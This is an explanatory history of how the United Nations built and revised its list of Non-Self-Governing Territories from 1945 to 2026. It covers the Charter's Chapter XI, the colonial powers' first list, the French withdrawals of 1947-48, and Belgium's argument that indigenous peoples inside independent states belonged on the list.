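# How the United Nations decided which peoples could claim self-determination: the list of Non-Self-Governing Territories, 1945 to 2026

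## What the list is and why someone has to decide who counts as a people

The United Nations list of Non-Self-Governing Territories is a register of places whose inhabitants do not yet fully govern themselves. It began in 1946, when eight member states gave the UN the names of 72 territories they administered. In 2026 it has 17 territories, home to nearly two million people, according to Global Issues' *UN chief urges renewed push to complete decolonization as 17 territories remain* (2026). The United Nations estimates that 750 million people, almost a third of the world's population, lived in dependent territories in 1945. More than 80 former colonies have become independent since.

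Most of the 17 territories still on the list are small islands. Populations range from about fifty in Pitcairn to roughly 600,000 in Western Sahara. The state that governs a listed territory is called its administering power, and the United Kingdom is the administering power for ten of them.

| Administering power | Territories on the list in 2026 |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Anguilla, Bermuda, British Virgin Islands, Cayman Islands, Falkland Islands (Malvinas), Gibraltar, Montserrat, Pitcairn, Saint Helena, Turks and Caicos Islands |
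| United States | American Samoa, Guam, United States Virgin Islands |
| France | French Polynesia, New Caledonia |
| New Zealand | Tokelau |
| None that accepts the role | Western Sahara |

Spain governed Western Sahara until 1976, when it told the UN Secretary-General that it considered itself free of any international responsibility for administering the territory. Morocco and the Frente Polisario, a movement that seeks self-determination for the Sahrawi people, have disputed the territory for decades.

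The people of a listed territory have a standing claim to self-determination and a yearly hearing at the UN. Peoples whose territories are not listed have usually had neither, so it matters a good deal who writes the list and by what rules.

### Self-determination and the question of who the people are

Self-determination is the right of a people to settle its own political status. Lawyers distinguish between external and internal self-determination. External self-determination means acquiring a state of one's own or leaving one state to join a different one. Internal self-determination means having such things as autonomy, language rights and civil rights within an existing state.

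Article 1(2) of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, includes respect for the "equal rights and self-determination of peoples" among the UN's purposes. The Charter does not define a people. In 1970 the General Assembly, the UN body in which every member state has one vote, listed the statuses a people may choose: independence, free association with an independent state (a voluntary link that the people may end), integration into one, or any other status it freely determines. The Assembly still gave no test for which groups were peoples.

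In 1956 Ivor Jennings, a British constitutional lawyer, criticized the doctrine of self-determination, which President Woodrow Wilson had made a slogan of the peace after the First World War. Jennings wrote that letting the people decide sounds reasonable but is ridiculous "because the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people". *Wilsonian Self-Determination and the Versailles Settlement* (Whelan, 1994) opens with the passage and treats it as the standard objection to Wilson's doctrine.

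A hypothetical colony has two islands, North with 600 voters and South with 400, and holds a referendum on independence. On North, 400 people vote for independence and 200 against. On South, 50 vote for it and 350 against. If the colony is one people, independence loses by 550 votes to 450, but if North is a people by itself, the same votes give independence a two-to-one win there. An earlier referendum on whether the islands belong together would not help, because someone would first have to decide whether to count that vote jointly or island by island.

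The peacemakers of 1919 had to decide who counted as a people. Wilson's Secretary of State, Robert Lansing, asked whether the president meant "a race, a territorial area, or a community". In Schleswig, on the border between Germany and Denmark, the organisers of the plebiscite had people vote in small units and then drew a new frontier through the province to fit the results. In Czechoslovakia, the Allies instead kept the new state whole, including border areas where Germans were the majority, and gave those Germans minority status. Whelan concludes that the difference between a "people", entitled to its own government, and a "minority", with a few protected rights, depends on where someone draws the boundary. The Allies drew new boundaries only through the territory of the states they had defeated.

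Whelan does not think this makes self-determination meaningless. In his view, the critics looked for only one kind of legal relation, a right with an identifiable holder and someone else who owes a matching duty, and dismissed the principle when they could not find it. He also argues that deciding who counts as a people is a political act that law can still govern. That is a fair answer to the charge of incoherence, but it does not refute Jennings's premise that someone has to decide. The practical question is who decides and under what constraints.

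### What the Charter requires

The UN's founders approached the problem by defining a category of territory. Chapter XI of the Charter (Articles 73 and 74) applies to "territories whose peoples have not yet attained a full measure of self-government". Mbengue (2012), in the encyclopedia entry *Non-Self-Governing Territories*, fairly calls this definition rather tautological. The chapter does not name the territories, set criteria for identifying them, or assign a body to apply such criteria.

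States that govern such territories accept "as a sacred trust" the obligation to promote the inhabitants' well-being, and recognise that the inhabitants' interests are paramount. Article 73 breaks the obligation into five parts:

- (a) to secure the peoples' political, economic, social and educational advancement, with respect for their culture, and to protect them against abuses;
- (b) to develop self-government, taking "due account of the political aspirations of the peoples";
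- (c) to further international peace and security;
- (d) to promote development and research;
- (e) to send the Secretary-General regular information on economic, social and educational conditions.

Article 74 adds a general principle of good-neighbourliness in social, economic and commercial matters. The words "independence" and "self-determination" occur in neither article.

The list grew out of a limited reporting duty in Article 73(e). States must send statistical and technical information about the territories they govern, but only "for information purposes". They may withhold some of it for security or constitutional reasons, and they need not report on political conditions. A territory is in effect on the list if a state must report on it, so the Assembly has sometimes settled a territory's status by deciding whether its ruler still had to report.

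The founders imposed far more obligations on states that governed trust territories, a separate class under Chapters XII and XIII. A territory entered the trusteeship system only by an individual agreement. The aims in the United Nations' *Chapter XII* include progress towards "self-government or independence", in line with the freely expressed wishes of the peoples concerned. The Trusteeship Council, a principal organ of the UN, supervised the governing states strictly. There were 11 trust territories, and the last, Palau, left American administration in 1994. The Charter provided no supervisor for the much larger number of colonies outside trusteeship. Mbengue points out that Chapter XI is the only part of the Charter titled "Declaration", which he reads as a sign that the drafters wanted a statement of principles and not clear-cut obligations. The Assembly created today's system of supervision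 through later resolutions.

### How a territory gets on the list and off it

Three bodies share the work. The Special Committee on Decolonization, which the General Assembly created in 1961, reviews the list each year, hears speakers from the territories and makes recommendations. It has 29 member states, and none of the four administering powers in the table above was a member in 2025. The Fourth Committee, which includes all UN members, considers the recommendations and prepares draft resolutions. The General Assembly makes the final decision.

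A territory can reach the list in two ways, as the United Nations explains in a guide of 2020. The state that governs it can volunteer it, which is how all 72 of the first entries got there. Otherwise the Assembly can list it, if necessary over that state's objections:

1. One or more member states put forward a draft resolution affirming that the territory is non-self-governing within the meaning of Chapter XI.
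2. Members debate whether the territory fits, with criteria that the Assembly adopted in 1960 as their guide.
3. The Assembly votes. If the resolution passes, the territory is on the list and, in the Assembly's view, the governing state owes reports on it.

The General Assembly added Portugal's territories to the list in 1960 and Southern Rhodesia in 1962. It restored New Caledonia in 1986 and French Polynesia in 2013, both of which had been on the list briefly in the 1940s. Only states can submit draft resolutions to the Assembly, so a movement that wants its territory on the list has to find a government willing to sponsor one.

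Removal normally runs as follows:

1. The territory's status changes, usually after its people have chosen independence, free association or integration.
2. The Special Committee considers whether the territory has met the conditions for removal and, if it thinks so, recommends removal.
3. The Assembly decides whether the people have exercised their right to self-determination, and takes the territory off.

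East Timor is the territory most recently removed from the list. In 1999 its voters rejected autonomy within Indonesia in a ballot run by the UN. The Assembly decided on 1 May 2002, on the Special Committee's recommendation, to remove the territory once it became independent, which it did on 20 May. In other cases the Assembly has simply found that an administering power no longer has to send information under Article 73(e), and members generally take that finding as grounds for removal. The United Nations describes its approach as "case-by-case", which gives the Assembly's majority at the time considerable discretion.

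The list stays the same in most years, and the UN bodies responsible for it follow the same yearly schedule. In 2025 the Special Committee opened its session in February, held a regional seminar in Timor-Leste in May and heard speakers in June. The Fourth Committee considered the draft resolutions later in the year. On 5 December the Assembly adopted 22 resolutions and one decision on decolonization, according to United Nations records. Most of the texts on single territories passed without a vote, but the one on Guam passed by 153 votes to 2, with 9 abstentions. In October 2026 the Fourth Committee voted on the Western Sahara text, which it had usually approved without a vote. The text passed by 152 to 2, with 7 abstentions. The United States and Israel voted against it and Morocco voted in favour, as allAfrica's *Western Sahara* (2026) reported.

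### What a place on the list brings

The most dependable benefit of being listed is attention. UN staff write a working paper on every listed territory each year, according to UN DPPA's *Decolonization*. Administering powers also send information under Article 73(e), but the Secretary-General's published account of it, *Information from Non-Self-Governing Territories transmitted under Article 73 e* (2026), is only four pages long, and two of those are an annex of the dates on which the information arrived.

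Leaders of listed territories can address the Special Committee, and so can petitioners, who are people or groups allowed to speak without representing a state. In June 2026 the premier of the British Virgin Islands used his address to call for constitutional powers that other British territories already have. In June 2025 the committee also granted hearings on Puerto Rico, even though the island left the list in the 1950s. Some listed territories also take a limited part in regional organisations. For example, five British territories in and around the Caribbean are associate members of the Caribbean Community.

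Visiting missions, in which committee members travel to a territory to see conditions there, are less certain. The United Nations' *Report of the Special Committee* (2025) says the Assembly has asked the committee to undertake at least one a year and calls on administering powers to facilitate them case by case. The United Nations' *Special Decolonization Committee Approves 3 Drafts Aimed at Bolstering UN's Support* (2026) records that petitioners speaking about Guam and the United States Virgin Islands asked the committee to visit, and that the delegates of Fiji and Papua New Guinea urged the UN to send a mission to New Caledonia. James Shri Bhagwan, a petitioner on New Caledonia, asked whether yearly discussion with no mission and no timetable was advancing freedom "or merely managing delay".

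Listing also matters in court. In its 2010 advisory opinion on Kosovo, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, said that international law had come to include "a right to independence for the peoples of non-self-governing territories". The Court said the same of peoples under "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation", so the list is not the only legal basis for independence, though the UN keeps no comparable register of those peoples. The Court made this remark as background to a different dispute. Kosovo was not on the list, and the Court did not rule on whether its people had such a right.

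Courts start from the opposite presumption for groups inside existing states. In its opinion on whether Quebec could secede, Canada's Supreme Court held that a people "normally" exercises self-determination within the state it already belongs to and has a right to secede only in narrow circumstances (Oklopcic 2018).

The UN cannot compel an administering power to meet its obligations to a listed territory. The General Assembly can only make requests in its resolutions on the territories, and the Charter sets no penalty for neglecting the obligations in Chapter XI. Western Sahara has been on the list since 1963, and its people have still not had a referendum on their status. Listing does not make a territory independent, and its people may prefer another status. Listing also does not give them a vote in the UN. Guam's representatives can speak about the resolution on Guam, but only member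 states can vote on it.

The list also names territories rather than peoples. When a territory is listed, the UN recognizes its people's claim to self-determination, within borders that a colonial government usually drew. Sharing a language, a history and a wish for self-rule does not qualify a group for the list, which is why it includes Pitcairn, with fifty inhabitants, but not Quebec, with millions.

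Disputes over whose wishes count can continue after a territory is listed. Gibraltar has been on the list since 1946. At the Special Committee's June 2026 meeting, a petitioner from the territory described its inhabitants as "a people governing themselves". Spain's delegate answered that the central principle in decolonizing Gibraltar was territorial integrity, the rule that a state's territory may not be broken up.

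## How the colonial powers wrote the first list, 1945 to 1948

Gibraltar is on the list because Britain put it there in 1946, and the governing states also supplied every other name on the first list. The wartime Allies had long disagreed about whether the United Nations should have any say over colonies.

### The bargain at San Francisco

In August 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill issued the Atlantic Charter, a statement of principles for the post-war world. The two governments soon disagreed about how it applied to colonies. According to Mbengue, the US State Department gave Roosevelt a draft "Declaration by the United Nations on National Independence" in March 1943, and the Americans sent it to London as a possible chapter of the future UN Charter. The British government rejected it as a threat to its control over its colonies. The Allies discussed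 plans for the UN at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944 and at Yalta in 1945 without agreeing on any text about colonies in general.

In their position paper for the UN's founding conference in San Francisco in April 1945, French officials wrote that "at San Francisco, France is gambling its definitive fate" (quoted in Pearson 2017, *Defending Empire at the United Nations*). They feared that the Americans would press them to give up their colonies, or that the conference would extend trusteeship, with its strict supervision, to every colony in the world. A pseudonymous writer in *The American Mercury* had proposed much the same that February.

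Britain then surprised the conference by offering its own draft. According to Mbengue, it did so because opinion had shifted towards treating colonies as a legitimate concern of other states, and because governments that accepted the idea expected the provisions to go into a non-binding annex. After quarrels over terms such as "self-government", the delegates compromised by putting the provisions in the Charter itself, as Chapter XI, but with the title "Declaration" and no body to supervise them. Mbengue thinks this was the most the colonial powers would have accepted.

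The colonial powers made a concession by accepting Article 73(e) of the UN Charter, which extended regular reporting to colonies in general. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had required such reports only on its mandates, the territories taken from Germany and the Ottoman Empire after the First World War. Nearly all the later fights over the list began with Article 73(e).

### A request for criteria

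In resolution 9 (I), adopted unanimously on 9 February 1946, the General Assembly declared that the obligations in Chapter XI were already in force and asked the Secretary-General to summarise in his annual report whatever information governments sent him.

The Secretary-General wrote to members on 29 June and asked, among other things, what factors should determine which territories Chapter XI covered. Hansard (1946), the record of the British Parliament, contains Britain's answer of 21 October. The government thought it "difficult to define in detail principles capable of general application", because the territories varied so much and so many states governed them. It thought the wording of Article 73(e) gave enough guidance, and it attached a list of the territories on which it proposed to report.

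The United States had already replied in August. It chose its territories "on the basis of a purely pragmatic approach", a phrase that the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the United States Representative* repeated in 1949. Two of the largest colonial powers had now answered the Secretary-General's request for criteria by naming territories instead.

Eight states answered in all. The UN General Assembly listed the results on 14 December 1946 in resolution 66 (I), *Transmission of Information under Article 73e of the Charter*. The resolution "notes" that governments had sent information on some territories and had declared that they intended to do so on others, but it does not rule that any of these territories was non-self-governing.

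| State | Already reported on | Reports promised | Total names |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 11 | 32 | 43 |
| France | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| United States | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| New Zealand | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Australia | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Belgium | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All eight | 36 | 38 | 74 |

The first list is usually said to contain 72 territories, but the resolution has 74 if each colony is counted separately, and American and UN documents from 1949 also give 74. The lower figure probably comes from counting three Pacific territories (the Gilbert and Ellice Islands, the Solomon Islands and Pitcairn) as one, because the end of the British entry groups them under a single High Commission.

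The entries on the list followed colonial administrative units. Britain's October letter had named the Windward Islands as one territory, but the resolution listed four islands in the group separately. French West Africa, which later became eight independent states, was a single entry, and so was Pitcairn, which had 202 inhabitants in 1936.

Delegates argued much more about a proposed temporary committee to examine the reports than about the names. The UN General Assembly's *Sixty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1946) records that the Assembly approved the paragraphs on yearly reports and summaries by 41 votes to none, with 4 abstentions. The paragraphs on the committee passed by only 28 to 15, with 7 abstentions. Seven of the eight reporting states voted against them, and the eighth, New Zealand, abstained.

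Britain's delegate, Thomas, said the information was technical and that examining it could not possibly be political. John Foster Dulles, for the United States, said he could think of no less efficient way to handle it than to surround the UN's staff with a committee of sixteen. Cuba's delegate, Pérez Cisneros, answered that the reports received so far had stayed in delegates' drawers and briefcases. He said they concerned "those millions of people whose voices are not heard in this Assembly".

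The eight reporting states held half the seats on the new committee. In 1947 the Assembly replaced it with another of the same make-up. This second committee could make recommendations on subjects such as education but, as Pearson records, "not with respect to individual territories", which made it hard for it to object if a government stopped reporting on one of them.

### Who was left off

Only UN members reported on their territories. Portugal and Spain did not join until 1955, so the first list omitted Angola, Mozambique, Goa, East Timor and Spain's colonies in Africa. These places appear only in later records, such as the United Nations' *List of former Trust and Non-Self-Governing Territories*. After joining, Portugal denied having any non-self-governing territories, but the General Assembly eventually overruled it.

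Members could also leave places off the list, as Britain did with Southern Rhodesia, Burma and Ceylon. Arthur Creech Jones, the British colonial secretary, told the Fourth Committee in October 1947 that Burma and Ceylon were fully responsible for their internal affairs and so fell outside Chapter XI, even though Britain still had a role in their external affairs. The Assembly accepted the omissions at the time but later added Southern Rhodesia.

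All 74 listed territories were geographically separate from the states that governed them, usually by an ocean. No 1946 resolution required this separation, which people later called the salt-water test. The pattern came from what eight governments chose to report. The Soviet Union governed Central Asian peoples whom the Russian Empire had conquered in the nineteenth century, but it named no territories. The Assembly elected it to the committee on information as one of the eight members that had none to report on.

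The same pattern excluded peoples living inside independent states, including the indigenous peoples of the Americas. Pearson considers this a real shortcoming in the UN's arrangements, though the colonial governments that pointed it out did so to defend their own empires. Belgium based a legal argument on this exclusion in the early 1950s.

The Assembly did not always accept a government's account of what a people wanted. On the afternoon it adopted resolution 66 (I), it also considered South West Africa, a former German colony that South Africa governed under a League mandate. South Africa's delegate said that an overwhelming majority of the inhabitants, European and non-European, wanted to join his country. The Assembly refused to agree to this union by 37 votes to none, with 9 abstentions, on the grounds that the African inhabitants could not yet express a considered opinion on such an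 important question. It recommended trusteeship instead. Resolution 66 (I) included no similar check on what the eight states said about their own colonies.

### States that claimed listed territories

Some members worried that voting for resolution 66 (I) would imply recognition of another state's title to land they claimed. Guatemala abstained in the Fourth Committee because the text named British Honduras, which Guatemala called Belize and regarded as its own, and its delegate repeated the objection before the full Assembly. Thomas replied that the dispute was about a boundary under a treaty of 1859 and that Britain would accept a judgment of the International Court of Justice. Guatemala wanted the Court to decide *ex aequo et bono*, based on fairness rather than strictly on law, but Britain refused.

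Argentina stated in committee that it did not recognise British sovereignty over the Falkland Islands. Britain said the same of Argentine sovereignty, and a footnote to the resolution records both statements. Argentina then abstained in the Assembly vote. The dispute became much larger in the 1960s.

Panama's objection went further. The United States had named the Panama Canal Zone, the strip of land it governed around the canal. On 14 November 1946 Panama's delegation argued that the Zone did not belong on the list, because it was not a non-self-governing territory and Panama held sovereignty over it. At the American delegate's request, the resolution refers to this statement in a footnote.

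Mexico's delegate offered a way round these disputes. He said that adopting the resolution recognised no state's sovereignty over any territory and only indicated which authorities were in fact responsible for governing it. Nobody contradicted him, and Thomas agreed that reporting carried no implications for sovereignty. This let rival claimants tolerate the list, and it is one reason why a territory can be on it while two states both claim to own it. The reservations made by Britain, Argentina and Guatemala concerned which state held title and did not address what the inhabitants wanted.

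Two of the reporting states made reservations. France supplied its 16 names "without prejudice to the future status of these territories". New Zealand reported on the Cook Islands while maintaining that they were an integral part of New Zealand.

### The withdrawals of 1947 and 1948

France soon used its reservation. In 1947 and 1948 the Secretary-General received no information on twelve of the territories in resolution 66 (I), of which nine were French, two British and one American. The Assembly had not voted on any of them. The Secretary-General's report *Information from Non-Self-Governing Territories* (1949) contains the French and British explanations.

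France stopped reporting in 1947 on Guadeloupe, Martinique, French Guiana and Réunion, which had become overseas departments, with much the same status as the departments of mainland France. The French government said that these territories had taken part in French political life for more than a century and had asked for complete assimilation. A law of 19 March 1946 had extended French legislation to them, and their people had the same status and parliamentary representation as anyone in France. The government considered them no more dependent than a province.

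France had a weaker case for removing New Caledonia, the French Establishments in Oceania (now French Polynesia) and Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, which had not become departments. It said only that their peoples "already enjoyed extensive political rights", that their regime "on the whole closely resembles" that of the departments, and that they had more seats per person in the French assemblies than mainland France. Seats in Paris are evidence of representation, but they do not show that a territory governs itself or that its people chose to join France. The letter mentions a request for assimilation from the departments but no comparable request from these three territories. The Assembly later put New Caledonia and French Polynesia back on the list.

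In 1948 France also stopped reporting on Indo-China and on its settlements in India. It said it had granted Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam self-government "to the extent of independence" within the French Union, the new association of France and its overseas possessions. France was then at war in Vietnam with the Viet Minh, a movement fighting for full independence. France said the settlements in India had received wide local liberties and already took part in the institutions of the Republic.

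The dates do not fit the French explanation well. The law on the departments dates from March 1946 and the constitution that created the French Union from October, yet in December France was still on record as reporting on all of these territories. Later laws and decrees filled in the details, but the main change of status, at least for the departments, came before the list.

Britain gave different reasons for its two. Malta had gained full responsibility for local self-government on 5 September 1947. Education, social policy and the economy were now the Maltese government's responsibility, so Britain called it "inappropriate, and indeed impossible" to keep reporting on them. Britain had sent no information on Pitcairn because there was so little to report, and it hoped to send some for 1948.

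The United States dropped the Canal Zone because Panama objected. It told the Secretary-General that the Zone's position under Article 73(e) was a matter for consultation between the two governments, and that it had never claimed that the Zone's status had changed. The UN's table of former territories nevertheless records a "change in status" for the Canal Zone in 1947.

### An obligation or a courtesy

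Whether a government could do this depended on what kind of promise Chapter XI was. The colonial powers stressed that it was a declaration and that the conference had deliberately not appointed anyone to supervise it. They also relied on Article 2(7) of the Charter, which bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. In 1947 a speaker in the UN General Assembly said that the powers had sovereignty over their colonies by the same title as over their home territory. In 1952 an official in France's overseas ministry wrote that if France still sent information, it did so "out of pure courtesy and not to satisfy any international obligation".

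Critics pointed first to the word "obligation" in Article 73, which the French jurist André Mathiot called "the language of law" in 1949. The Philippine delegate had argued in 1946 that the drafters would not have included Chapter XI if it bound nobody. In the UN General Assembly in 1947, a speaker disputed Belgium's claim that non-self-governing territories were part of the state that ruled them. The speaker said Chapter XI treated them as "a separate category altogether", with self-government as the eventual aim.

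The critics had the stronger argument on whether a duty existed. The colonial powers had joined the unanimous vote for resolution 9 (I), and Thomas himself had told the Assembly that Britain was "under an obligation" to report on British Honduras. The powers had the stronger argument on supervision, which the Charter provided only for trust territories. Neither argument settled who decides when the duty ends. A governing state that decides alone can release itself by announcing that a territory has become self-governing, but Chapter XI does not mention any power of the Assembly to decide.

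India raised the missing reports in the Fourth Committee in 1948. Its delegate argued that when a territory became self-governing, the committee had a right to know what had changed. Britain was willing to tell the Secretary-General as a courtesy, but denied that the UN could examine political information. New Zealand agreed with India in principle but worried that detailed constitutional information would lead the Assembly to debate whether a government had been justified in stopping its reports, and then to try to define a non-self-governing territory. Over the next decade, the Assembly did more or less that.

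Most states without colonies were willing to compromise that year, while the Soviet Union and its allies attacked the colonial powers for exploitation, according to *Information From Non-self-governing Territories*, a New Zealand account of the session. On 3 November 1948 the Assembly unanimously adopted a mild text, resolution 222 (III), *Cessation of the transmission of information under Article 73e of the Charter*. The Assembly welcomed any progress towards self-government since 1946. It considered it essential that governments tell the UN of any constitutional change that led them to think further reports unnecessary, and asked them to send the relevant constitution, law or order within six months. It did not require any government to resume reporting, nor did it claim the power to reject an explanation.

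The Secretary-General wrote to the three governments in January 1949, naming the twelve territories and setting a deadline of 3 May. Britain answered in March. France's delegation forwarded its letter on 5 May with a set of constitutional texts. In the letter, France first recalled that deciding which peoples were not yet self-governing was "exclusively within the competence" of the states that administered them. The United States replied on 18 August, according to a UN addendum, and maintained that the resolution did not apply to the Canal Zone.

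## Belgium's argument that peoples inside independent states belonged on the list, 1950 to 1955

Belgium accepted that it owed the UN reports on the Congo, its only entry on the list. In the early 1950s its diplomats began to argue that the list was far too short because it left out subordinated peoples living inside independent states. Fernand van Langenhove, Belgium's ambassador to the UN, defended this argument, which became known as the Belgian thesis, in *The question of the aborigines before the United Nations* (1954). According to *Defending Empire at the United Nations*, his central complaint was that the UN criticised the treatment of dependent peoples in colonies but exempted independent countries from the same scrutiny.

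### The argument and the peoples it named

In January 1952 the General Assembly asked member states how to decide whether a territory was still non-self-governing. Nineteen replied, and most took this as a question about when a state could stop reporting. Belgium began with which peoples Chapter XI covered at all. Le Hodey (1953), in *Budget du Ministère des Affaires Etrangères et du Commerce Extérieur*, a report to the Belgian parliament, reprinted the government's statement. Its argument has four steps:

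1. Chapter XI protects peoples who have not yet attained a full measure of self-government.
2. Many such peoples live inside independent states. Some are almost completely isolated, some deal with officials but keep to their own customs, and others have left traditional life but cannot yet take a full part in public affairs. Belgium said that all three groups existed both in colonies and in independent countries.
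3. States had already accepted a duty towards them. In Article 23(b) of the League of Nations Covenant, members promised just treatment to the native inhabitants of territories under their control. Belgium regarded this as the origin of Chapter XI and thought it hardly conceivable that states had meant to escape the promise by signing the Charter.
4. Every state that governs such peoples therefore owes the reports required by Article 73(e).

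Belgium anticipated the objection that isolated peoples already ran their own affairs. It answered that this kind of autonomy was the start of a people's political development, and that self-government under the Charter required more.

The statement ended with a list of peoples in at least 22 countries on whom no government had reported. Most of the figures came from International Labour Organization (ILO) publications.

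| Country | Some of the peoples named | Population given |
|---|---|---|
| India | Gonds, Santhals, Bhils, Oraons | 25,000,000 |
| Mexico | Maya, Zapotecs, Otomi, Mixtecs | 3,000,000 |
| Bolivia | Quechua, Aymara, Guarayos | 2,200,000 |
| Guatemala | Quiché, Cakchiquel, Mam | 2,000,000 |
| Ecuador | Quechua, Jibaros, Zaparos | 1,800,000 |
| Brazil | Speakers of Tupi-Guarani, Carib and other languages | 800,000 to 1,500,000 |
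| United States | 230 tribes | 394,000 |
| New Zealand | Maori | 115,000 |

Belgium's list included Australia, New Zealand and the United States, which reported on colonies of their own, so Belgium was not targeting only its critics.

The Dayaks of Borneo were Belgium's most awkward example for its opponents. The Netherlands had included them in its reports on the Dutch East Indies, but the reports stopped when sovereignty passed to Indonesia. The Dayaks still lived on an island across the sea from the capital. Belgium argued that a change of ruler had ended the UN's interest in them, whether or not they had become more self-governing.

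### The replies

Latin American and Asian governments replied that Chapter XI was about colonies. The United Nations' *Fourth Committee, 276th Meeting* (1952) records that Argentina's delegate cited a resolution of the American states on the emancipation of the continent. The resolution, which did not mention peoples whom the American republics had conquered, stated that emancipation would remain incomplete while any American people lived under a colonial regime or any non-American country occupied territory on the continent.

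The Charter's text and history support this reply. The negotiations that produced Chapter XI were about colonies. Article 74 contrasts "the territories to which this Chapter applies" with members' "metropolitan areas", which makes little sense if the chapter also covers peoples inside those areas. The League precedent Belgium cited was weaker than it looked, because Article 23(b) of the League Covenant required just treatment but no reports, and the United States had never joined the League.

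But many of the same governments wanted a broad reading of Chapter XI when it applied to colonial powers. India's delegate called the Charter "a living document" whose meaning should expand from year to year. Pierre Ryckmans, a former governor-general of the Congo who spoke for Belgium, answered that he could accept this if the expansion covered every people that needed protection. He objected to states that sent no information about peoples under their own rule yet demanded more of the colonial powers than the Charter did. Australia's delegate, Forsyth, similarly complained in the Fourth Committee that when Belgium's delegate asked for a broad reading, the members who usually favoured one "drew back and said that he was out of order". A strict reading of Chapter XI rules out the Belgian thesis, but it also weakens the case for much of the supervision that the majority was trying to build.

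The governments also replied that their indigenous inhabitants were citizens, unlike colonial subjects. Belgium pointed out that some American constitutions gave citizenship only to people who could read and write or who spoke the official language. It also cited an unnamed Asian federation, plainly India, that let state governors suspend ordinary laws in tribal areas. Even where the law treated everyone alike, Belgium said, many indigenous people could not use their rights and were "strangers in their own country".

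This reply was the majority's weakest, because representation in a national parliament does not make a people self-governing. New Caledonia had seats in Paris and was still not self-governing. The contrast with the Congo was real, since Africans there had no vote in Belgian elections, but it showed only that the Congolese were worse off than peoples inside independent states.

Opponents suspected that Belgium wanted to weaken criticism of its rule in the Congo, and the evidence supports them. Le Hodey told parliament that nothing in the Charter placed Belgium's work in the Congo under UN control, and a foreign ministry note in the same report attributed the anti-colonialism of former colonies to irrational anti-European ideology. Pearson, in *Defending Empire at the United Nations*, judges that the thesis was "undoubtedly connected" to a wish to shield human rights abuses in Belgium's African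 colonies. Her judgment is sound, but Belgium's motive does not determine whether the Quechua or the Santhals governed themselves.

Belgium held that reports under Article 73(e) were for information only and that the UN had no right to discuss them, so a place on the list would have brought indigenous peoples inside independent states only a yearly file of statistics. Belgium's statement did not propose that they should choose their own political status. It also identified them by their supposed "inferior level of civilisation", which is an argument for guardianship and does not support the claim of an educated population under foreign rule.

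### Why the thesis lost

None of the 1952 votes that le Hodey reports was on the thesis itself. Belgium did get a chapter on its views into the report of the committee studying how to recognise self-government. The committee adopted the report by 7 votes to none, with France and Australia abstaining, but the chapter did not commit the other members to Belgium's views.

Belgium did worse in the Commission on Human Rights, which debated two recommendations on self-determination that year. The first was that states grant it to peoples in their colonies and trust territories who demanded self-government. The second, from Lebanon, was a request for details of how far colonial peoples already exercised it. Joseph Nisot, for Belgium, objected that the first left out peoples who lived as minorities under a government of a different race, and he asked why Lebanon's text applied only to certain states.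 The Commission adopted the first by 11 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions, and the second by 11 to 4, with 3 abstentions. Belgium, France and Australia voted against both.

In November the Fourth Committee debated a draft resolution that mentioned "other questions that may arise concerning the existence of an obligation" to report. The Dutch delegate asked whether these words referred to territories on which nobody had yet reported, or to the wider obligations that Belgium had raised. Indonesia objected to the words. Venezuela, one of the sponsors, conceded that they were vague and said it would not oppose deleting them. Deleting them would have removed wording that Belgium might have used to support its argument.

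Belgium was also asking for support from the governments it accused. In its note, the foreign ministry counted 40 of the UN's then 60 members in what it called the anti-colonial majority: 5 in the Soviet group, 19 in Latin America and 16 in Asia, the Middle East and Africa. At least 18 of the 40 were on Belgium's list of countries with unreported peoples, and the colonial powers had too few votes to win without them.

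Forsyth warned against letting the Assembly decide when reports should stop, because it could then logically decide when they should start, and could examine "the constitutional and factual situation in every Member State" to do so. In Bolivia and Guatemala, the peoples on Belgium's list were most of the population. Under the Belgian thesis, the two governments would have had to report on these peoples, which would have put them in the same legal position as the Belgian administration in the Congo. They would also have faced the kind of questioning that they wanted the UN to direct at Belgium.

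### Belgium leaves the committee

Belgium had a seat on the UN committee that examined colonial reports, but denied that the committee had any right to supervise its rule. In September 1952 its delegate, Ryckmans, told the committee that he was attending because Belgium was willing to cooperate, and that it accepted no obligation. He refused to vote on a text against racial discrimination in the listed territories, because Belgium wanted the UN to study discrimination everywhere. The text passed by 13 votes to none, with France and Australia abstaining.

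In October he told the committee that its debates were biased and sterile from the start. He said that some whites in the Congo had racial prejudices and some Hindus in India had caste prejudices. He would gladly discuss the problem with India's delegate, Shiva Rao, but not "as an accused facing his accuser". He proposed meetings of technical experts from colonial and independent countries instead. Such meetings could have helped with problems both kinds of country shared, such as schooling in minority languages, but they would not have settled whether a people had the right to leave the state that ruled it.

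The committee voted 13 to 3 to recommend that it continue for three more years, with Belgium, France and Britain against. Belgium stopped taking part in 1953, though it went on sending reports on the Congo, and the committee continued without it. Ryckmans maintained that Belgium's refusal to take part had nothing to do with denying the UN's authority and that Belgium wanted the Charter's principles "respected in their fullest meaning". His account is hard to reconcile with what the government was telling the Belgian parliament. By leaving, Belgium also lost one of the main places where it could press its case.

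Belgium kept making the argument. Another report to the Belgian parliament, *Budgets du Ministère des Affaires Etrangères et du Commerce Extérieur* (Pierson, 1955), gave the thesis its own heading, and van Langenhove lectured on aboriginal populations at the Hague Academy of International Law in 1956.

### How the salt-water test followed

The phrase "salt water" came from defenders of empire. In a 1947 speech, the British colonial official Hilton Poynton attacked the belief that a state may take other peoples' land by expanding overland, as Russia had done, but becomes an oppressor if it crosses the sea. Sir Alan Burns, a British representative at the UN, later called this belief the "Salt Water Fallacy". Burns applied the same criticism to the Americas, where he said educated minorities practised "internal colonialism" over indigenous populations.

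The first list already followed this pattern. According to Belgium's statement, only one of the territories then reported on, probably Alaska, was separated from its ruler by land rather than sea. The Assembly's draft guidance in 1952 was broader and included the question of whether land, sea "or other natural obstacles" affected a territory's relations with the central government. Belgium used this wording to argue that deserts and jungles could cut off a people as effectively as an ocean.

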